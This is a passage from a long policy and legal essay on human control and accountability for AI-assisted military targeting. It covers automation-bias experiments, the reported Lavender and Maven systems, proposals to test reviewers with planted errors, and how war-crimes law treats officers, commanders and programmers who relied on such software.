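| Weaker | Weaker | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |

Students deferred more to the better system, as the formula predicted, and were aware of doing so. The large discrepancy is in the second row, where weaker students had almost four times the calculated influence over the outcome. They overestimated their own ability and performed worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the coloured squares. Giving people more influence over a decision therefore doesn't necessarily improve it. Someone who wants humans to decide more and also wants fewer wrongful deaths may sometimes have to choose between those goals.

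A second experiment tested the prediction about values with 30 students, who all had the harder version of the task. One system used the threshold that suited the students' own rewards. The other was just as sensitive but was tuned to miss almost nothing, so it flagged 99.6 per cent of the defective products and also 65 per cent of the good ones. The students relied much less on the over-cautious system. Their measured share was 0.43 with the matching system (0.12 calculated) and 0.85 with the over-cautious one (0.73 calculated). Their felt contribution also rose, from 2.3 to 4.2. A program tuned to miss no enemy fighters would have a similar fault, and analysts who knew this might start making more of the decisions themselves.

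Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the calculated and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98. A strong correlation between six pairs of averages doesn't show that the formula can predict what a particular person will do. The "felt" figures come from students' ratings of how much they had used the system and relied on it, which isn't the same as feeling that they would be to blame for a mistake.

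The students' sense of how much they had contributed depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their actual contribution. This complicates Devitt's proposal to ask operators, before an army puts a system into service, where they feel in control. Someone who has heard that a program is excellent may report having little influence over decisions they often change.

The students saw after every trial whether they had been right, so within 50 trials they could learn which system to trust. This is the biggest difference from targeting, where an analyst who approves a strike may never find out whether the man killed was a fighter.

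### Deference when the task is to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments that came closer to the military case. Participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill them. After each participant made a judgement, a robot gave its opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement contained no information about the target, but participants still reversed their judgements in most of these cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and a more humanlike appearance increased trust only modestly.

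The factory students trusted a good system too little, while Holbrook's participants trusted a useless one too much. These results are compatible, since both groups had trouble judging how reliable the machine was. Together they suggest that people can't be relied on to defer when the machine is good and resist when it isn't. A person who decides before seeing the recommendation at least leaves evidence of what they thought. In Holbrook's experiments, that evidence showed that many participants were right at first and switched to a wrong answer after the robot disagreed.

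In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied who is most likely to defer to AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice attributed to either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, not trained analysts, and the study compared people with different levels of knowledge instead of teaching anyone. Still, it raises the possibility that a short introductory course could make officers more confident in a program without making them better at spotting its errors.

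Lauren Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns against treating human approval as a safeguard in itself. She gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because a computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make crashes more likely. Kahn considers the pilot still responsible, although by Douer and Meyer's formula a pilot who obeys has almost no share of the responsibility.

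Her example shows that an armed force can hold someone responsible for supervising a process without wanting them to control it. But a catapult launch is a narrow task that the navy has repeated many times, and everyone on deck sees at once if it fails. Neither is usually true of a list of suspected fighters, so the pilot has much better reason to trust the computer than the analyst has to trust the list.

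### Whether having to explain makes people check

People who expect to answer for their mistakes may check a machine's recommendations more carefully, so accountability may affect how much they decide as well as what happens to them afterwards. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with a simulated flight task. They counted how often participants missed a problem because the automated aid gave no alert, and how often participants followed the aid even though more reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors.

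Results with professionals were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots through a simulated flight and told some that they would have to justify their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the finding can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking.

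No comparable result exists for officers approving real strikes, but the simulations suggest that what people have to answer for matters. An analyst who must explain wrong identifications has a reason to open the evidence, while one who must explain delays has a reason not to.

### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news outlet, published testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that the Israeli army reportedly used to identify suspected fighters in Gaza. The officers said the program scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak had marked 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and described himself as a "stamp of approval".

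The officers also described a decision made at a higher level. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the program right in about 90 per cent of cases. The army then authorised its widespread use, and the officers said that nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence behind each name from then on.

The army denied the central claim, saying it didn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal and military criteria.

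*Testing the Limits* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, cites the two figures as reported and treats such systems as preserving human control only in name. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, a hundred people would need about 46 shifts. Enough analysts could therefore have reviewed the names thoroughly, unless the fighting couldn't wait that long.

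If the officers' account is accurate, a 20-second check could catch one kind of error, a woman on a list of men, but couldn't reveal that a man had once borrowed a fighter's phone. At the sample's error rate, a list of 37,000 names would contain about 3,700 mistakes, and an officer who made only this check couldn't find most of them. Whoever authorised the program after seeing the sample could have ordered a proper review.

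If the army's account is accurate, the 20-second review may have been only one of several steps, and other analysts may have done the real checking. The two accounts differ on a question of fact that the army's own records could probably settle. It would help to know how often reviewers rejected a name and what they looked at before deciding.

### Seconds instead of days

Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Much of the time saved may have come from no longer having to move detections between systems by hand, so people didn't necessarily look at each target for only a few seconds. But Stanley's figures don't show how much of the remaining time people spent examining evidence,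 so we can't tell from them whether those people could have noticed an error.

An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a hypothetical operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm what a system has already detected and classified. It argues that this confirmation may reassure the public but may also become "a ritual". It also questions whether someone else needs to repeat a commander's judgement in the final second if the commander has already set the area, the rules and the conditions for stopping.

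Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, considers a last-minute human override the least reliable way to correct a machine's mistake. In his example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers must judge any white van they see by its movements, timing and surroundings. He argues that engineers can build those cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier. When a situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, he thinks a tired soldier under pressure is unlikely to do better.

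He would have people decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against civilian deaths, and then watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong. Engineers and purchasing officers would also be accountable, and those who cut corners would face more serious consequences than those who followed sound procedures.

Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator has no more information than the machine, and weaker if a soldier can see something the machine can't, such as a neighbour waving from the back of the van. The people Santoro wants monitoring the system would also need to find out which strikes had been mistakes. Without that feedback, they might not notice that a program had started to confuse delivery vans with military ones.

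Witnesses raised similar worries in Congress on 16 September 2026, at the hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

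Human Rights Watch had set out part of the reasoning in June in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), which argues that automation bias, opaque software and the use of statistics in place of legal judgement all weaken a person's ability to apply the law of war. The organisation fears that protection for civilians will gradually decline as states come to accept probabilities instead of that judgement. The laboratory results make this plausible, but the commission's witness list included nobody from the Defense Department, the institution that could say how often its officers reject a recommendation.

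### Planted errors

The Pentagon may not have usable records of how much its reviewers decide when they approve an AI recommendation. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. Without a record of what the software recommended, nobody can estimate even roughly how much the person decided. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, want legislators to question defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Legislators could start by asking for approval rates, the time spent on each target and the evidence that reviewers opened.

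Approval rates alone cannot distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. To do that, an army would have to plant errors in the machine's recommendations, as airport security agencies do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. It could run these tests in exercises with real analysts, real software and the pace of an actual campaign, where a missed error would not kill anyone.

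Suppose two analysts each receive 1,000 recommended targets, 50 of which the organisers know to be wrong. The first rejects 45 of the wrong targets and 10 of the others. The second rejects 3 of the wrong targets and 52 of the others. Both approve 945 targets, but only the first has shown that the job allows a person to recognise a mistake. With 50 planted errors, chance would typically shift the measured detection rate of an analyst whose true rate is 90 per cent by about four percentage points, much less than the difference between these analysts' rates of 90 and 6 per cent.

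The analysts should also record their own judgement on a random sample of the targets before they see the recommendation. That would show how often the software changed their minds and whether their judgement improved as a result. The organisers could give some analysts 20 seconds and others ten minutes, give some a separate source of evidence, and tell half that they would have to explain their errors to a board. A team judging the same cases without the software would provide part of the comparison that neither Heller nor Bo had figures for.

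If analysts caught most of the planted errors at the speed of a real campaign, Hegseth's statement that humans make the decisions would be well supported, and it would be fair to ask an analyst why they missed an obvious error. If analysts caught hardly any errors when given 20 seconds but most when given ten minutes, the officer who set the pace would have more to explain than the analyst who approved the recommendation.

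## Whether war-crimes law reaches people who relied on a machine

A test with planted errors could show that an analyst missed something obvious, or that an officer set a pace at which nobody could have noticed it, but a prosecutor would need more than that. Criminal courts can convict someone only if what they did fits the definition of an offence, and most war crimes depend on what the accused knew or intended. Software that makes honest mistakes easier may therefore protect people whom almost everyone would blame. Abhimanyu George Jain's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (2021) describes the responsibility gap as the possibility that nobody has the state of mind the crime requires when an attack is carried out by an algorithm, or by a human relying on one.

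### The duty to check a target

The law of war requires armies to take precautions in attack, which means doing everything feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. The main source of this rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the Protocol but accepts the rule as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, explains that the rule requires diligence, not every possible measure. What is feasible also depends on rank. A general may be able to order new satellite pictures of a whole province, while a lieutenant may only be able to ask for another hour.

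States disagree about how much an army must find out before it attacks. Kumar writes that Australia, France, the Netherlands and Côte d'Ivoire take the rule to require accurate intelligence about the area, including the location of protected buildings. Under the American Law of War Manual, soldiers should act in good faith on the information available at the time. Since 2023, the manual has also required them to presume that a building is protected unless that information indicates otherwise.

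Neither approach settles whether a program's recommendation is enough to overcome that presumption. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that such programs will unavoidably make some errors. That is a good reason to treat a score as a lead that someone still has to check, at least when another source is available.

The duty to take precautions also covers people who set up the software. Marta Bo, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), notes that military planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses and have it flag old data. She argues that failing to do this properly would in itself violate that duty.

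A violation of the law of war isn't necessarily a war crime. Rona, in *The Iranian School Strike*, gives the example of the rule that prisoners of war may have musical instruments. An officer who confiscates a prisoner's guitar breaks the Third Geneva Convention, but apparently no war-crimes law punishes it. Rona helped draft the detailed definitions of crimes for the International Criminal Court (ICC). He recalls that the drafters deliberately left out the failure to take precautions because they thought the standard was too vague for criminal punishment. Protocol I doesn't make that failure a crime either, as Bo (2022) notes in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

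Rona thinks American law goes further and can treat inadequate precautions as a war crime. The War Crimes Act incorporates an article of a 1907 Hague convention that requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings as far as possible. These include hospitals, places that collect the sick and wounded, and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. The list fits a clinic well but doesn't mention blocks of flats. The article also sets out this duty without specifying a state of mind, so a court would first have to decide how careless an officer must have been.

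### Recklessness and the word "wilfully"

The mental element of a crime is the state of mind that the crime requires. Someone who attacks a clinic might want to kill the patients, or might be practically certain that patients will die. A reckless attacker knows that patients might die and attacks anyway, while a negligent one carelessly fails to notice the risk. Most people who rely on a machine are reckless or negligent at worst, so the outcome of a trial may depend on whether the court considers recklessness enough to convict.

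Under Protocol I, "wilfully" attacking civilians and killing or seriously injuring them is a grave breach, which states must treat as a crime. In the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" covers someone who isn't certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". It doesn't cover people who weren't thinking about the consequences, although negligence may be enough for disciplinary action, according to Crimes of War.

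The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) adopted this definition in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003). General Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo for almost two years while his troops shelled the city and sniped at its inhabitants. The judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. When there is doubt about who the victims were, the prosecution must show that no reasonable person in the circumstances could have taken them for fighters. The judgment also covers attackers who "should have been aware" that their victims were civilians. That sounds like negligence, which the judges had just excluded, and a summary published by the ICTY mentions only actual awareness. The tribunal's appeals judges later confirmed that recklessness is enough, according to the Case Matrix Network, which collects such rulings.

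*Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) disputes the whole line of cases. Cox, a former US Army lawyer, argues that the judges copied the ICRC's commentary without examining it, and that the commentary had borrowed its definition from a rule about people in enemy hands. A guard knows who the prisoner is and normally has no military reason to hurt him, whereas a soldier in combat is allowed to use force and often can't be sure who he is facing. Cox thinks that applying a standard suited to guards to soldiers in combat would turn many accidents into war crimes.

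Cox also found that the tribunal never convicted anyone for a merely reckless attack. In *Galić* and two later cases about shelling, the judges recited the standard but concluded the attacks were deliberate, or at least that the accused knew they were hitting civilians. So the tribunal never had to decide whether to convict an officer who thought a building was probably military and took a chance. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, whom Kumar quotes, believed the law allowed a conviction in a similar case, where someone shells a town without wanting to kill civilians but at a high and unjustifiable risk to them.

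The ICC's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* sets a higher bar. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the *Katanga* judgment, which the Case Matrix Network quotes, the court held that a person is guilty of attacking civilians only if they intended the civilians to be the object of the attack and knew that they were civilians.

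Negotiators considered including recklessness in Article 30 but dropped it. Cox quotes a delegate who recalled that it "suffered banishment by consensus". Bo reports that lawyers still disagree about whether someone who foresees a risk and accepts it can count as acting intentionally. But ICC judges have little room to lower this standard, because the court's statute forbids them to extend a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

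### General offences in American military law

American forces generally take "wilfully" to mean a deliberate act with an intended result, so recklessness alone isn't enough. Kumar recounts that the US military decided its attack on the Kunduz hospital hadn't been a war crime because the label typically applies to intentional acts.

Prosecutors also seldom charge American service members with war crimes by name. They ordinarily charge violations of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the armed forces' criminal code, which doesn't list any war crimes. A soldier who kills a prisoner in Iraq faces the same murder charge as one who kills his wife in Los Angeles. Geoffrey Corn and Rachel VanLandingham, former military lawyers quoted by Kumar, think this hides what is distinctive about a war crime and weakens deterrence. Even Cox, who is sceptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful, has said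 that murder and manslaughter charges are a poor fit for targeting errors.

General offences have one advantage for a prosecutor, because some punish carelessness. Involuntary manslaughter requires culpable negligence, which is carelessness that shows disregard for foreseeable harm to others, and neglect of duty requires less. In theory, an American court martial could therefore convict a careless officer whom the ICC would have to acquit. But soldiers may lawfully kill in war, so the prosecutor would have to show that the officer lost that protection by being careless about the target.

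### Mistake of fact

An officer who relied on a machine will usually claim a mistake of fact, meaning that they believed the target was military. Under the ICC statute, such a mistake excuses the accused only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The crime of attacking civilians requires knowing that the people attacked were civilians, so an officer who honestly believed a building was a weapons workshop has a complete defence, even if the belief was foolish.

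The test in *Galić* is stricter, since a belief that no reasonable person could have held may not protect the accused. For manslaughter by carelessness, a careless mistake may itself make the officer guilty. How much a machine's recommendation helps the officer therefore depends on the legal test. The recommendation is strong evidence that the belief was honest, but whether the belief was also reasonable depends on how good the machine was and what else the officer could have checked.

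### One false target under each standard

Suppose a program identifies a building as a rocket workshop and recommends striking it. The building is a clinic, and the strike kills twelve people. Tests have shown that one in ten of the buildings the program recommends is civilian. The officer approves the strike a day ahead, and a new satellite photograph, which takes ten minutes to order and read, would have shown patients at the door. The table gives the likely legal result for five versions of this officer. The first version differs in that cloud hides the door and every other available source looks normal.

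| What the officer knew and did | Failure to take precautions? | War crime under Protocol I, as in *Galić*? | War crime under the Rome Statute? | American military offence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the error rate, made every feasible check, found nothing | No | No | No | No |
| Had never heard the error rate, skipped the photograph | Probably | Probably not | No | Perhaps neglect of duty |
| Knew the error rate, skipped the photograph | Yes | Arguable | Almost certainly not | Neglect of duty, arguably manslaughter |
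| Ignored an analyst's warning that patients used the building | Yes | Probably | Only if judges infer knowledge | Neglect of duty, probably manslaughter |
| Saw the patients and approved the strike anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Murder |

The legal systems all agree on how to treat the most careful officer and how to treat the murderous one. They differ on how to treat officers who took a risk, and people who rely on a machine are most likely to fall into this group.

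The error rate alone doesn't make an officer reckless, because the risk must also be unjustified. Suppose photographs reveal eight in ten of the program's mistakes, and a wrong strike kills twelve civilians on average. Without a photograph, the expected number of civilian deaths per recommended target is 0.1 × 12, or 1.2. With one, it falls to 0.02 × 12, or 0.24. An officer who skips the photograph saves ten minutes but adds nearly one expected death. That is hard to justify if the building will still be there tomorrow, though it might be justifiable if rockets were already being launched from the roof.

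The number of targets also matters. An officer who approves one unchecked target can say that it was probably military. But if each target independently has a 10 per cent chance of being civilian, the chance that at least one is civilian is about 52 per cent for seven targets (1 − 0.9⁷) and 99 per cent for 44. A prosecutor at the ICC might argue that someone who approves 44 unchecked targets is aware that a civilian building will be hit "in the ordinary course of events".

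I doubt many defence lawyers would lose sleep over this argument.

The crime requires the accused to know that the people under attack are civilians, and this officer doesn't know which building is the wrong one. The argument would also apply to officers in careful armies, since any army that carries out thousands of strikes is practically certain to make some mistakes. A court using the argument would need a way to tell a careless campaign from a careful one, and the obvious way is to look at the skipped checks.

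Approving a whole list without reading it may come closer to an indiscriminate attack. Rona says that charge normally applies when the attacker is indifferent to what will be struck. Bo notes that neither Protocol I nor the Rome Statute has a separate crime of failing to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the ICC have both dealt with such attacks under the crime of attacking civilians. Using that crime raises the question of intent again, because a person who doesn't care what they hit differs from one who aims at civilians.

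The table would look the same if a human analyst with the same error rate had recommended the clinic, which fits Heller's point that honest mistakes already go unpunished. Automation does change the evidence, however. An army seldom has a figure for how often a particular analyst is wrong, but it may well have one for a program, and a signed briefing note that mentions the 10 per cent error rate would help prove that the officer knew of the risk.

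Recklessness requires awareness of the risk at the time, and working with the program may also weaken that awareness. After a long run of correct recommendations, the officer may no longer be thinking about the error rate. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of an earlier article by Bo, concludes that even a lower mental element would not be met in most cases where humans and machines work together, because autonomy changes the conditions in which people think and decide.

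### Skipped checks as evidence

Skipping a check can help to prove a war crime, although it isn't one itself. Bo told the Asser Institute that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the crime requires. Judges have to infer what an officer was thinking, and in *Katanga* the ICC accepted that they may infer an intention to attack civilians from facts such as the weapons used and the number and status of the victims.

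Even Cox reads the reasonable-person test in *Galić* as a tool for inferring what the accused believed. If no reasonable officer could have believed that the building was military, the judges may conclude that the accused officer didn't believe it either. On that reading, the test doesn't change the required mental element, but it lets the court reject an implausible excuse.

A machine makes such excuses more plausible. An officer who skipped the photograph may not have cared who was inside, or may have assumed the program had already examined the latest pictures. The record would look the same in both cases, but other facts could distinguish them. If the officer ordered photographs for targets near friendly troops but never for targets near civilians, indifference is a better explanation than trust. If everyone in the unit skipped the photograph, the omission is weak evidence of one officer's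 attitude but better evidence against the superior who allowed it.

JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* argues that targeting errors of this kind aren't war crimes because intent is missing and the law doesn't punish negligence. Bo agrees that negligence isn't enough, but the two disagree about when a failure is too gross to be believably explained as negligence. JusticeInfo allows that the law's approach could change if algorithmic errors become more frequent. An officer who has read reports of several such errors and still doesn't order a photograph looks much more like someone who accepts the risk.

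### Failing to stop an attack

The officer in these examples acts by approving the strike. People who supervise autonomous weapons may only be able to stop a strike, so a prosecutor would have to charge them with an omission. Bo observes that the treaties define unlawful attacks with active verbs such as "launching" and "directing". Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act, and most national criminal laws accept that a person can commit a crime by omission. The Rome Statute has no general clause on omissions because its negotiators deleted a draft provision, and scholars disagree about what its absence means.

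The duty to act is easier to establish, because the rules on precautions require people to suspend an attack they expect to be unlawful, and Bo thinks this arguably applies to an operator who monitors a weapon. But courts generally convict for an omission only if the accused was able to act, and an operator who had two seconds to recognise a bus and press a button may not have been.

In Douer and Meyer's model, approving attacks is equivalent to being able to veto them, but in a criminal trial the difference between approving an attack and failing to veto it could decide the case. An army that switched from approvals to vetoes might put its operators beyond the reach of the ICC without changing anything they see on the screen. Bo expects such omissions to become more important as people move into supervisory jobs, so this uncertainty is likely to matter more.

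### Command responsibility

If the officer who approved the strike has a defence, a prosecutor may look further up the chain. Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. It appeals to people who want to close the gap because it can reach carelessness. A military commander may be guilty over crimes that he or she merely should have known about, although the person who carries out the attack must normally have intent and knowledge. Article 28 of the ICC statute has five elements for military commanders:

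1. The commander had effective control over the forces.
2. Those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
3. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or were about to.
4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities.
5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

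Suppose a colonel runs the unit that approved the strike on the clinic. She knew the program's error rate and told her officers to skip the photographs to save time. She clearly controlled the officers. She failed to take reasonable measures, since she could have ordered the photographs or suspended the program, and her order led directly to the deaths. But the officer who approved the strike honestly believed that the building was a workshop. Under the Rome Statute he committed no crime, so the colonel isn't liable for failing to prevent one.

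The knowledge element fails for the same reason. The colonel knew that her officers would make mistakes, which is different from knowing that they were about to commit crimes. Perversely, the more she persuades her officers to trust the program, the safer she is from liability under this doctrine.

The program can't take the officer's place as the subordinate who committed the crime, because it has no intent or knowledge. A judge who treated it as part of the colonel's "forces" would probably be extending the definition by analogy. Civilian superiors are harder still to convict, because the prosecution must prove that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

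Protocol I has broader wording. Under Article 86, superiors may bear "penal or disciplinary responsibility" if they had information that should have alerted them to a subordinate's "breach" of the Protocol and took no feasible measures against it. Skipping a feasible check is a breach even when it isn't a crime, so the article seems to cover the colonel, but it leaves open whether her responsibility is penal or only disciplinary. Rona is more confident about prosecution. He thinks people who set policies may be easier to prosecute than those who carry out attacks, and that a commander could face trial if she should have known her policies would lead to deadly violations.

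The ICC can also hold a superior directly responsible. Its statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. If the colonel knew that the building was a clinic and used the program to pass it as a target to an unsuspecting officer, she could be liable even though he was innocent. She would need intent and knowledge of her own, so a commander who was merely careless wouldn't be liable on this basis.

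### Proposals to extend command responsibility

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt command responsibility and the rules on accessories (people who help someone else commit a crime) to decision-support systems. Courts could begin without waiting for a new treaty. But both doctrines normally require that someone else committed a crime. Judges would have to drop that requirement or treat reckless reliance on a machine as itself a crime, and the ICC's ban on analogy is an obstacle to both.

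Legislators could instead presume that a commander who authorises a high-risk targeting program is reckless, and let the commander rebut the presumption by showing tests, checks and records. This would help prosecutors, because the army holds most of the evidence, and it would give commanders a strong reason to keep good records. But the Rome Statute protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof, so the ICC couldn't apply such a rule unless states changed the treaty.

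Scharf and Bazzy mention a stricter proposal, strict liability, but reject it in favour of their own. It would make a commander liable for a wrongful strike whatever he or she knew or did. The usual objection is that this punishes people without fault. In the clinic example, the officer who made every feasible check and found nothing would be guilty along with the colonel who forbade the photographs. Commanders would also have less reason to make checks, except to prevent wrongful strikes, because they would be liable for such a strike whether or not they had checked.

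The objection is weaker against a rule limited to commanders who should have known of the danger and did nothing. Carelessness with other people's lives is a fault, and command responsibility already punishes it, but only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Without that condition, a court could call someone a war criminal for a death that nobody chose or knowingly risked. A separate offence with a lower maximum sentence would address much of this concern.

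Whether a commander should have known also depends on what the army allowed them to find out. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army journal, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on recommendations from a system they didn't build or review and can't fully audit. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles, but according to the article it doesn't yet define an operational standard. Convicting that commander for the system's hidden flaws would create another crumple zone at a higher rank. The colonel's case is different because she knew the error rate and gave the order that removed the check.

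### What would settle the question

No court has yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system, as Bo noted in 2025. The most useful case would be one where the judges found that the accused knew of a serious risk, skipped an easy check, and sincerely thought the target was probably military. An appeals court ruling on those facts would have to decide whether recklessness is enough to convict, which the Yugoslavia tribunal never had to do. A ruling from the ICC would settle the question there, but it wouldn't bind an American court martial.

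Changing the law would be clearer and fairer to defendants, who would know the rule in advance. Article 30 allows individual crimes to have their own mental element. States could therefore add an offence of skipping a feasible check and attacking a target while consciously disregarding a substantial risk that it is civilian. The officer who knew the error rate and skipped the photograph could then be guilty, but not the officer who made every check. States could create a second offence for commanders who deploy a targeting program, or keep using it, while disregarding the same kind of risk, even if no subordinate committed a crime. An amendment to the list of war crimes would bind only the member states that accepted it. Congress could write both offences into American military law by itself.

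Neither offence would cover the officer who had never heard the error rate, since nobody can consciously disregard a risk they don't know about. An army could exploit this by not telling its officers the rate. To prevent that, the law would also have to require someone to tell every approving officer how often the program is wrong, and to record that they had done so.

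## Whether designers, companies and states can be made to answer

The engineers who built and tested a program usually know best how often it is wrong, and many of them work for a contractor. Whether automation widens the accountability surface depends partly on whether anyone can hold them accountable through criminal law, civil suits against their employers or claims against the state.

### Programmers and testers

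To convict a programmer of committing a war crime, a prosecutor would have to show that the programmer's work caused the attack, that it was connected with an armed conflict, and that the programmer had the required state of mind. Bo examines these requirements in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), which compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars.

Courts usually begin with causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the accused's conduct. For software, this test catches too many people, because it covers everyone who wrote a line of code the weapon needed. Bo would narrow it to risks that the programmer could foresee and that fell within the programmer's own job. A badly designed method of recognising targets could then count against its programmer, but images that somebody else had mislabelled generally wouldn't, nor would an enemy's unexpected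 change of tactics. In her discussion of cars, Bo also puts the design of the driver's display outside the programmer's job.

That limit is fair to individuals, but it lets a company reduce its employees' exposure by dividing the work. In the invented clinic strike, the target developer saw a score but not the photographs behind it. If one team wrote the classifier, another designed the screen, and nobody was assigned to check whether a user could spot a mistake, each engineer could say that someone else was responsible for the fatal risk.

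The delay between writing the code and the deaths causes a separate problem. Under the Rome Statute, the conduct must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. It is hard to show that this is true of an engineer who finished a program three years before the war. Bo replies that programmers may write or upgrade software during a war, and that their control arguably continues until the effects of their decisions appear. The first reply seems stronger, because an engineer who adjusts the target settings a week before a strike is doing much the same work as the targeting staff.

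A war crime requires more than carelessness, so the most likely defendant is someone who knew about a flaw and delivered the program anyway. The data engineer in the clinic example knew how few clinics the training pictures included, so she could foresee that the program would eventually mistake a clinic for something else. She didn't know which clinic, in which war, or whether an officer would catch the mistake first. A court might convict her where recklessness is enough, but the ICC almost certainly wouldn't.

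A prosecutor might instead charge her with helping someone else commit a crime, an option that Bo's chapter leaves aside. The Rome Statute generally requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an engineer who wants to sell a working product has no such purpose. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that the accomplice knew the help would contribute to the crime. Both rules require a crime to assist. In Heller's example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones, and the officer who switched it on is innocent, so it is unclear whose crime the tester aided.

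Accomplice liability works much better if an army deliberately attacks civilians and an engineer keeps maintaining its software after learning of the attacks. But the officers are guilty in that case too, so the doctrine adds defendants to a case that already has some. It does little about the honest mistakes that worry people most.

Ordinary criminal law can punish carelessness, but prosecutors may hesitate to use it against developers. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, authorities dropped their criminal investigation of the company in March 2019 and later charged the safety driver. Bo considers this typical of how people assign responsibility for autonomous vehicles.

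Some philosophers appeal instead to designers' sense of duty. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that designers may not be blameworthy for what an autonomous system does, but argues that their special connection with it obliges them to take responsibility anyway. He complains that computing professionals can otherwise accept praise for their inventions while avoiding demands to repair the damage. A designer who agreed with him might tell investigators everything she knew about the missing clinics, but nothing would compel her to, and her employment contract might forbid it.

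### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) states that this review must come before the weapon's first use. Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. A review adds someone to the chain of responsibility who must form and sign a judgement about the technology.

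The article doesn't specify whether it covers decision-support systems. An army could argue that a program that ranks buildings applies no force, and that armies don't conduct legal reviews of binoculars. The opposing argument is that a "method of warfare" includes how an army chooses what to attack, and that software that determines what an analyst looks at is part of that choice. One possible test is whether a change in the program's output would change which targets the army hits. Maven would clearly qualify. A digital map would too, which may make the test look too broad, but out-of-date maps contributed to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

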